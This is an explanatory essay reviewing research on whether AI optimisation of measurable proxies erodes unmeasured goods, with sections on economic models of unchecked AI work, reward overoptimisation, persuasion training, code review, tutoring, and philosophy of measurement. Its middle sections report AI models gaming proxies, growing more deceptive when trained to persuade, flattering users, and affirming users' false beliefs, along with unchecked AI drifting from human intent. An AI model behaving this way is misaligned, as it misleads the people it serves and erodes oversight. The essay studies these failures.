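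States that live on oil money are a rough test of whether governments stay accountable when they depend less on their citizens. They need less tax, and many political scientists believe that this makes them less accountable. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a fall in the government's need for tax, at least while it still needs people as workers, soldiers and officials. Every state in history has needed its people for at least one of these things, so neither Norway nor the oil states that fared worse can show what would happen if a state needed them for none.

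The argument is also weaker for people who can still vote. Democracies pay pensions to citizens who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote and partly because younger relatives care about them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a vote is worth less when AI shapes what voters know and officials no longer have to carry out the result. That answer assumes people have lost control over information and officials, which researchers could look for separately, and their paper proposes ways to track it.

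### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn part of the worry into an economic model. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They argue that once AI makes such work cheap, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check it. In the simpler version of their model, each task has two costs:

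cost to automate = i / K

cost to check = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, from 0 to 1, K is the computing power and knowledge available to AI, w is the wage, t is the time until the result of the work becomes clear, and S is the checker's experience. The time t can range from milliseconds for a mistake in a computer program to years for an investment in a new company. A firm automates a task if that costs less than the wage, and it checks the result if checking costs less than a fixed budget.

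These two decisions divide work into four zones. The table shows how an imaginary economy of 100 tasks might be split between them.

| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: 40 tasks | Runaway Risk Zone: 20 tasks |
| Costly to automate | Human Artisan Zone: 20 tasks | Pure Tacit Zone: 20 tasks |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Both shares are 60 percent in this example, so the gap is zero, even though AI does 20 tasks that nobody checks. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the danger comes from those unchecked tasks. They use the gap to approximate the unchecked share, and the approximation becomes exact once AI can do everything cheaply. If AI did all 100 tasks and people could still check only 60, the gap and the unchecked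 share would both be 40 percent.

They expect the gap to widen for two reasons. AI gets cheaper as computing power grows, and experts speed this up whenever their corrections become training data. People also get worse at checking, because they gain experience by doing routine work that AI now does. In the model, experience settles at the time spent on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If people spend 40 percent of their time on routine work and 10 percent on practice, and lose a tenth of their experience each year, their experience settles at 5. If routine work falls to 10 percent of their time, it settles at 2, and checking the same task costs two and a half times as much.

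Unchecked systems also drift away from what people intended. Catalini and colleagues measure alignment from 0 to 1 and show that it settles at

alignment = T / (T + η × gap)

where T is the share of people's time that goes into steering and checking AI, and η is how quickly systems drift when nobody corrects them. With a gap of 0.4 and η equal to 1, people who give a tenth of their time to oversight end up with an alignment of 0.2. If they give half their time, it is about 0.56.

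The share of AI work that wastes resources is the unchecked share multiplied by the shortfall in alignment. With 40 percent of the work unchecked, that comes to 32 percent of all AI work in the first case and 18 percent in the second. This work looks successful, as when an AI tutor in one of the paper's examples earns high satisfaction scores by giving pupils answers they should have struggled to find. If such work grows faster than useful work, measured output soars while people get less of what they want and lose control. Catalini and colleagues call this a Hollow Economy and expect it to end in a sudden shock, when many hidden faults come to light together, whereas in Christiano's scenario there may never be such a moment.

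### What the model proves and what it assumes

Some results follow directly from the equations. If computing power keeps growing while wages stay the same, AI eventually does every task. The share of work that AI does and people check cannot exceed the share that people can afford to check. If people do less routine work without extra practice, they become less able to check AI's work. If there is a gap and nobody oversees the systems, alignment decays towards zero.

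The alarming conclusions rely on further assumptions, several of which are doubtful:

- Wages and checking budgets do not adjust. In practice a firm might spend more on checking after an expensive failure, and Catalini and colleagues want laws on liability to bring this about.
- People don't spend the time that AI saves them on practice. If they moved all the hours saved in the example above into equally good practice, experience would stay at 5.
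- The gap causes drift. This is built into the equation for alignment, not derived from anything about how AI works, and nobody knows the value of η.
- An AI checker makes many of the same mistakes as the system it checks. Catalini and colleagues assume that this makes drift much worse, but a checker built differently might catch errors that people miss.
- Unchecked work adds nothing to useful output. Yet an accurate translation is still useful if nobody has checked it.

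The Hollow Economy is less firmly established than the other results. Catalini and colleagues only sketch the conditions that would tip an economy into it, and leave the full mathematics to a later version. The model therefore doesn't show that a Hollow Economy is likely, but it does identify things that could be measured, such as how much AI work goes unchecked and whether junior staff still get enough practice to become good checkers.

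AI could also reduce the cost of checking by making results clear sooner, for example by monitoring a bridge continuously instead of waiting for cracks. The monitoring data would also make the inspector's job easier to automate. Whether the gap grows then depends on whether the cost of checking or the cost of automating falls faster, which the equations don't determine.

### What each forecast would look like

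Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asked in the comments on Christiano's essay whether it described a future catastrophe or current events. He wrote that long before machine learning, institutions were already neglecting whatever they couldn't measure quickly. If so, another institution that pursues measurable targets would not be evidence that AI makes the problem worse. Testing each forecast requires an observation that would be surprising if AI were simply making people richer.

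| Forecast | What one would observe | What a harmless boom would share |
|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Official scores improve while held-out measures of the same goods stall or fall. Reforms replace one failed score with another. | Growing wealth, fewer complaints and less reported crime |
| Clarke | Institutions keep using systems that they know are harmful, and few people remain who could do the work instead. | Heavy reliance on AI, and fewer people training for jobs it does well |
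| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Governments and companies respond less to people's wishes as they need less of their work and tax. | A smaller share of income going to wages, and more decisions made by AI |
| Catalini and colleagues | People check a shrinking share of AI work. Serious faults later appear in work that had passed its tests. | Fast growth, fewer junior jobs, and less checking because AI has become more reliable |

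Most of the observations in the middle column take longer to collect than those in the right column. A statistics office can report growth within weeks, but a fault in an investment or a bridge may take years to appear, and a government's indifference to its citizens may not show until they ask for something it does not want to give. So a country heading for a Hollow Economy and one in an ordinary boom could publish almost the same figures for the first few years.

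## Experiments and usage data on AI systems

Researchers who test a single AI system can record its score and a held-out measure on the same day, whereas it may take years to distinguish a Hollow Economy from a boom using national statistics. They have done so for sales pitches, computer code, school exercises and ordinary chatbot conversations. The held-out measure fell in some studies and rose in others. It fell most clearly where the people or programs scoring the work could not check it.

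### A curve that peaks

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of the AI company OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then used those as proxies.

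In one method, called best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gain in the true score closely followed

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers differ from what the model would normally write, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and falls to zero when d is 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulated website had shown a similar rise and fall, but this experiment used working language models. Those models were small by current standards, however, and another model's scores stood in for the truth.

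### Models trained to persuade

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou tested how training models to win customers, votes or attention affects the models' honesty. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each learned to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty readers from short biographies, and each reader compared two versions of each message and chose one.

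El and Zou tried two training methods. The simpler one trained the model to imitate the version most readers preferred. The other, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o compared each message with the source material and flagged false claims, a measure held out from training. The table gives the results for text feedback.

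| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages flagged as false or misleading, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

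The largest change was in the number of false social media posts by Qwen, which rose from about 17 to 49. One post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80, while the source article reported at least 78. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The sales results are much weaker. Qwen made about four more misleading pitches out of 1,024, and its pitches hardly sold any better. The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method.

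Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, income and similar facts, the trained models again won more contests, but harmful content fell in 7 of 20 comparisons, up from 2 of 20 with the first audience. Misleading sales claims and populist language rose in every comparison with both audiences, though El and Zou acknowledge that populism can express genuine public feeling.

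The simulated readers saw only the messages, so they could not penalise invented details. One sales pitch described a watch case as having a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned. El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions, and the participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, almost exactly the share that the simulation predicted. This confirms that training made the model more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the cause. A model trained with a penalty for false claims might have been chosen just as often.

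Training on people's approval has also made models more truthful. In 2022 OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on people's choices between answers. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions, the models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the model they were built from. On tasks that required them to use only a supplied text, they made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Raters could check these answers against the supplied text, which may be why approval and accuracy rose together.

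### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests are a convenient way to score computer code because a machine can run them in seconds. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with a reviewer's judgement. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the project developers' tests, which it could not see, 38 percent of the time.

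METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could accept unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of the four, a third of the time people took to do the whole job, and a count of passed tests would have missed that work.

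In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers worked on three well-known Python projects and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by treating 68 percent as a perfect score, so a model with an approval rate of 34 percent would score 50 percent.

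Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were just badly written. The comparison is harsh in one respect, because the models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

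Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some were written to check one particular change and could reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and would have accepted a change for only one of those problems.

A gap between the two measures doesn't mean that the unscored qualities are declining. In METR's study, the approval rate rose with newer models, but about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. That difference is uncertain. It shrank to about 4 points when METR counted only models that were the best available when released, and in one of the three projects approval rose faster than test scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the tests did not score.

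Newer models have since replaced all of these. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But the newer models still do worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

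Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly warns that the acceleration it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to work that is harder to check. So far, the evidence from code resembles that from English clinics, where most unrewarded care kept improving but fell behind. The lag could still matter if organisations shift, as Christiano predicted, towards work that AI makes cheap.

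### Practising with a chatbot

In schoolwork, the answer matters less than what the pupil learns by producing it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each session, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and pupils worked through practice problems, then sat an exam without books or laptops.

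The researchers assigned each class one kind of help during practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third set had a tutor based on the same model, with instructions that contained the correct solutions and directions to give hints instead of answers. The table shows average scores out of 100. The score for each chatbot is the textbook classes' average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

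| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not improve exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were helping pupils learn.

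In the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report that pupils' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" The chatbot answered correctly only about half the time. But its mistakes don't seem to be the main cause of the lower exam scores, because pupils did not do clearly worse on exam problems when the chatbot tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problem. The researchers conclude that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch.

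Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less than the others, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Each exam followed directly after the practice, so the trial did not test whether the harm lasted. It took place in autumn 2023 and used GPT-4, which is long out of date.

Other trials have found that AI helps students learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and an AI tutor. The tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Students with unrestricted access to the tutor did significantly better than those who had to read on their own before using it, which surprised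 the researchers.

Different incentives may explain the contrast. In Turkey, the practice problems counted towards pupils' grades, so copying an answer brought an immediate reward. Fischer and colleagues rewarded their students for the exam, where an answer copied during preparation would have been little help. The studies also differed in the students' age, subject and software, so comparing them can't show whether incentives caused the contrast.

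Brookings, a US research institute, reviews four recent randomised trials of tutoring platforms that use AI and reports gains in learning. In a further trial, at ten high schools in Taipei, an algorithm used pupils' conversations with an AI tutor to choose practice problems of suitable difficulty. After a five-month programming course, pupils whose problems were chosen this way scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI than pupils who worked through the problems in a fixed order. Both groups had the same AI tutor, the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton, so the result shows that the design of an AI tool affects how much pupils learn, but not whether they learned more than they would have without AI.

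### Faster work that was also better

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. Customers also became more polite and asked to speak to a manager less often, which a count of resolved problems would not have shown.

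Staff also seem to have learned from the assistant. During software outages, those who had used it still worked faster than they had before they had it. The result in Turkey was the reverse, perhaps because the staff here had to read each suggestion and decide whether it suited the customer. The most experienced workers, however, gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The company had trained the assistant partly on conversations by its best staff, so those staff had less to learn from it.

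### What users approve of

Developers also use people's ratings of a chatbot's replies as a score. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a small trial with real users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for flattery and trusted the good test results. Users soon posted absurd examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. The public had noticed a loss that OpenAI's indicators did not detect at all, and the company reversed it within a week. The flattery was unusually blatant,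 though, and OpenAI could easily go back to the older model.

A milder form of the problem could go on for much longer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of one in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in a single week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud also helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

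- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- the person's value judgements do not reflect their own values;
- the person's actions do not fit those values.

In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature. It might also draft a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment in this sense, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

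A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mostly counts conversations with the potential to disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, users believed they were being stalked or had a divine mission, and Claude told them they were right. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

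Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 percent they had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it. The ratings are also imprecise. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and "mild" is within one level of "moderate".

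The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users had acted against their values. Users marked Claude down for losses they had noticed, but those who believed something false did not know it was false.

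Conversations with this potential also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be new models, a change in who leaves ratings, or a change in how much people confide in a chatbot.

High ratings matter most if developers train models to earn them. To test the effect of selecting for high scores, Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to select from up to 32 answers to each. Selecting from more answers changed the share of disempowering replies little. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore did not have the bias found in users' ratings, but did not correct for it either.

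Social media companies have relied on users' reactions for much longer. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithm, which favoured posts likely to attract clicks and replies, with a chronological feed. In 2023, they asked roughly 800 users what they thought of posts from each feed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed.

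Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choice of political posts. When the researchers reordered posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more posts they already agreed with. Stated preferences are a proxy too, and they can leave out the value of hearing from opponents. Twitter, now called X, has since changed its algorithm.

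### From one system to a society

An experiment on a single system leaves out how people would respond to it. A customer who is promised a silicone watch case and receives a plastic one can return it, and the seller who made the false claim may be breaking US consumer-protection law. Software maintainers already protect their projects by rejecting bad code. El and Zou suggest that training on real people's feedback might reduce false claims, because people can draw on outside knowledge.

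These corrections depend on people who can still judge and reject the work. METR notes that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes and reviews more code, in which case their approval would no longer be an independent check. El and Zou describe a market in which one AI system sells to another that shops for a customer. The seller's system would then learn whatever persuades the buyer's system, and the pitch might never be read by a person.

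Few of the studies can test whether AI speeds up the loss of unmeasured values, because that requires a comparison with people who face the same incentives without AI. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, not with human copywriters on commission, who also exaggerate. Sharma and colleagues had no data on what users would have heard from a friend or an online forum. The studies of the Turkish school, Fischer's university students and the support centre did compare people with and without AI, and only the school study found a clear overall loss.

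Sharma and colleagues argue that before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. They suggest that if the teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects the human members' values less faithfully, many small losses could add up and important work across the economy could drift away from what people want.

The researchers' own data give this argument little support so far. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1 percent of those about software, which accounted for some 40 percent of all use. The problem therefore seems concentrated in private life, not in the commercial work where such competition would take place. But the researchers were looking for distorted beliefs, values and actions, so their figures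 would not have included a programmer who accepts code that passes its tests but that nobody can maintain.

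## Why some goods resist counting

A project could get a fair idea of whether people will be able to maintain a piece of code by timing how long strangers take to repair it, though nobody has an easy test for this. It is much less obvious what anyone could time or count to learn how much a friendship is worth. Some philosophers think that no measure could capture a good like friendship. If they are right, even a perfect set of held-out measures would give no reliable warning of its loss.

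### Bad measures, missing measures and impossible ones

Institutions count some goods badly. Body mass index, a person's weight divided by the square of their height, is a poor guide to one person's health. But the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out in a conversation with Yascha Mounk, *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, that if a whole country's average jumped by five points, health officials would know something had happened. The remedy is a better measure, or a better use for the same one, though this may be harder than it sounds. Many philosophers now think a measure of something value-laden can succeed if the choices behind it match the values of the people it affects. Ohnesorge replies in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* that they have not argued for the basic premise of this view.

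Other goods have no trusted measure yet. Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not whether it contained anything new. *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* (Demes, 2026) reports that a British government research unit launched a competition in September 2025 for tools that could judge a paper's novelty on publication. The organisers had experts rate a random sample of papers in their own fields, kept the ratings hidden from entrants, and scored each tool by how closely it matched them. The winning method is now a working prototype, and OpenAlex, a free index of research, is considering whether to publish scores. If funders rewarded high scores, authors might learn to make ordinary papers look new, but that would be another case of Goodhart's law, not proof that novelty can't be counted.

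An uncountable good is one that no measure could capture without losing or changing what matters in it. Nguyen mostly defends a weaker claim. He tells Mounk that he is less interested in what a very subtle science could track than in which measures large institutions will notice. He suggests in *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from his book *The Score* (2026), that large-scale data works best for things that stay the same from place to place, that people can count mechanically, and that involve no value decision. Antibiotics are a good example, because they work in most human bodies and a laboratory can check whether the bacteria have gone. A ministry may miss a good that fails these tests, even if a neighbour can see it clearly. Several of the usual arguments for uncountable goods support only the weaker claim that large institutions may miss them.

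### No common scale

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some pairs of goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Others use the word more broadly, to include goods that can be ranked but not measured in a common unit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, oatmeal may clearly be a better breakfast than cereal, although nobody can say how much better.

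A standard argument for Raz's version begins with someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist who thinks neither is better. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. But many people would still be undecided at the higher salary, so the careers were apparently not equal to begin with.

Raz also applied the idea to friendship. Most people would refuse money to give up a friend, and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thought this reaction was part of friendship itself, so anyone without it is incapable of friendship. The philosopher Ruth Chang challenges this reasoning in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, arguing that people might be just as indignant if friendship were comparable with money and worth far more.

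Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, deny that any two goods are incomparable. They argue that if each of two things can be compared with something in a given respect, one of the two must be at least as good as the other in that respect. Some of their arguments assume that a good thing is always better than one that is not good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to those arguments, and the dispute continues.

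Even if Raz is right, an institution can count two incommensurable goods separately, but it can't add them together without inventing an exchange rate. In 1948 a cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service valued each visitor's day in a park at 12.5 cents. No observation could have shown that this figure was right. The rest of the calculation was ordinary accounting, which made the result look objective, and Nguyen calls this objectivity laundering.

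Incommensurable goods would also be a problem for the mathematical models. Neth's condition for harm requires people to judge that a world without some good would be worse than today's. If a gain in happiness and a loss of beauty can't be measured on the same scale, the new world might be neither better nor worse, and the condition would not settle whether anyone should object.

### Knowledge that does not travel

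The old English hide, like the Irish "farm of two cows", measured land by whether it would support a family. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, takes the example from the historian Theodore Porter, who explains that governments replaced such units with acres because a distant clerk could add up acres, while only local people could judge the size of a hide.

Scott's metis is a kind of local knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described something similar in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), writing that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how.

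But a skill that nobody can put into words may still have countable results. An experimenter can record how many faces a person recognises, and software now recognises faces although no programmer wrote down the rules. The hide was also a number, and it was a better measure than the acre of whether land could feed a family. It failed only when someone who did not know the soil had to check it. So this argument shows that information gets lost on its way to a distant office, but it does not show that the good is uncountable.

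The argument that some goods resist counting is stronger for symbols. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) describes the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The objects stood for achievement and social standing, so a complete record of the trades would not have explained why anyone took the risk. Kommers and colleagues still think institutions could record such meanings in words, and they hope AI could process the descriptions in bulk.

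Health is also hard to measure because what counts as healthy depends on what a person wants to do. A single score for knee health would not suit all three people in an example Nguyen bases on the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes. An Olympic sprinter might accept pain in old age for a chance at a medal, a casual climber might accept some pain to keep climbing into his sixties, and someone else might mainly want to walk without pain.

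Since the 1960s some clinics have partly addressed this problem with goal attainment scaling, in which each patient sets personal goals and staff later rate how far the patient has reached them. The score then reflects the patient's own values, but a 2 doesn't mean the same thing for a sprinter as for a walker, which makes the scores less useful for comparing hospitals.

### Fines, rankings and wine scores

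Counting a good, or charging for it, can also change it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) reports that the number of late parents roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Perhaps parents had seen lateness as an imposition on the teacher, and now saw it as a service they could buy.

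This is good evidence that a price can change how people see an obligation, though a much larger fine might have reduced lateness. But it is poor evidence against counting, because the researchers recorded lateness at all ten centres and it did not rise at the four that did not fine parents.

Published rankings damaged American law schools. Nguyen draws on *Engines of Anxiety*, in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe how schools once pursued different missions, such as legal research, corporate work or helping poor communities nearby. Then *US News and World Report* began to rank them, largely by entrants' grades and test scores and graduates' employment. A school that kept an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost applicants and donations. Most schools eventually gave up their original missions.

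Some of the schools' response was only gaming. Rothfeld (2026), reviewing Nguyen's book in *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*, repeats his report that schools encouraged unlikely applicants so that they could reject more people. But the lost missions were a real change in what the schools did. The fault lay partly in publishing a single list, since a guide that let applicants choose their own weights might have caused less harm. Schools also could not easily leave the ranking. When Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data in 2022, the magazine revised its formula but still ranked them using public information.

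Wine scores have changed how wine is made. Professional tasters score wine without food, because a wine that is superb with roast chicken may be overpowered by a peppery steak. High scores raise sales, so many growers now make what critics call fruit bombs, which taste impressive alone but add little to a meal. Unpublished scores would not have had this effect, and most goods can be counted without harm if nobody's income or standing depends on the count.

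### Goods that exist between people

The philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some goods are irreducibly social. Two friends in conversation are doing something together, and its value is more than the sum of their private experiences. A statistic that adds up what individuals report can therefore miss that value.

Friendship is a simple example of a good that resists counting. In *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (2016), Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues asked 84 people taking the same course how close they were to each of the others. People nearly always expected the friends they named to name them back, but only about half of the friendships were mutual. If the researchers had only asked how many friends each person had, they would have badly overestimated the number of mutual friendships. They found the error by asking both people, which suggests that an institution can count some relational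 goods if it studies pairs instead of individuals, although it would still learn little from matching answers about what the two people share.

### Losses too slow to notice

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. A long decline could therefore look small to everyone who saw only part of it.

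Loren McClenachan measured a decline in the size of trophy fish using holiday photographs from Key West, Florida, where tourists posed beside the largest fish from each trip. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys with Historical Photographs* (2009), she estimates that the average trophy fish weighed about 20 kilograms in 1956 and 2.3 kilograms in 2007. Customers were still paying about as much for a day's fishing.

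The loss was hard to notice because it was slow, but the fish could still be counted. The same is true of any slow change for which someone kept early records. If neighbours in thousands of towns gradually become less willing to help each other, there may be no old photographs to examine. Slow, scattered losses are a strong reason to start recording early, but they do not show that any good is uncountable.

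### Value capture

People might notice an uncounted loss without statistics, as Tanzanian farmers did, but Nguyen's account of value capture explains why they sometimes don't. His paper begins with a couple, John and Shelley, who wore step-counting Fitbit wristbands on a European holiday with friends. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goal. Nguyen doubts they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

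Value capture happens, on his definition, when three things are true:

- A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, usually as a number.
- They adopt that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

People can freely choose to use a measure. A walker who checks every few months whether counting steps still makes her feel better has not been captured by the number, because she remains ready to drop it. A future immigration lawyer who weighs a school's rank against what it teaches has not been captured either.

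Most prospective law students seemed to care about the rankings directly, according to Espeland and Sauder, although this is hard to separate from a sensible interest in what employers think. Law school administrators may have chased the rankings only because their budgets depended on them. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, gives clearer evidence that people can care about a ranking for its own sake. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that its creators published it with a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their rank, though a higher rank brought no money or other concrete reward.

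Nguyen's main objection is that borrowed values fit badly. He follows the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people improve their goals by living with them and noticing whether they feel interested or bored. Nguyen did this as a rock climber. He first learned to pay attention to how he moved by pursuing the sport's difficulty grades. After about five years he stopped improving, and chasing grades made him miserable. He began to climb moderate routes as elegantly as he could, and enjoyed the sport again. Nobody can adjust an institution's metric this way, because it is useful only if it means the same thing to everyone.

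Captured people may not report a loss for two reasons. Some now describe their values differently, so they see no loss. Others describe their values as they did before but apply them differently, which Nguyen calls application capture. For example, an academic may sincerely say that she values truth and wisdom, but judge every paper she writes by its citations. A survey of her values would show no change, and she might report high life satisfaction for the same reason. In a lecture, Nguyen adds that very clear values narrow people's attention, so they stop looking for anything those values leave out. For example, someone who grew up drinking intensely fruity wines may never discover what wine can do for a meal.

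Anyone looking for capture risks treating both complaints and contentment as proof of it. Some people who come to prefer a simpler goal have just changed their minds. But Nguyen's argument can be tested because it is about well-being. If he is right, people who adopt a metric unaltered should end up more bored or worn out than similar people who adapt it. His own misery while rock climbing was such a sign, and he noticed it without any theory.

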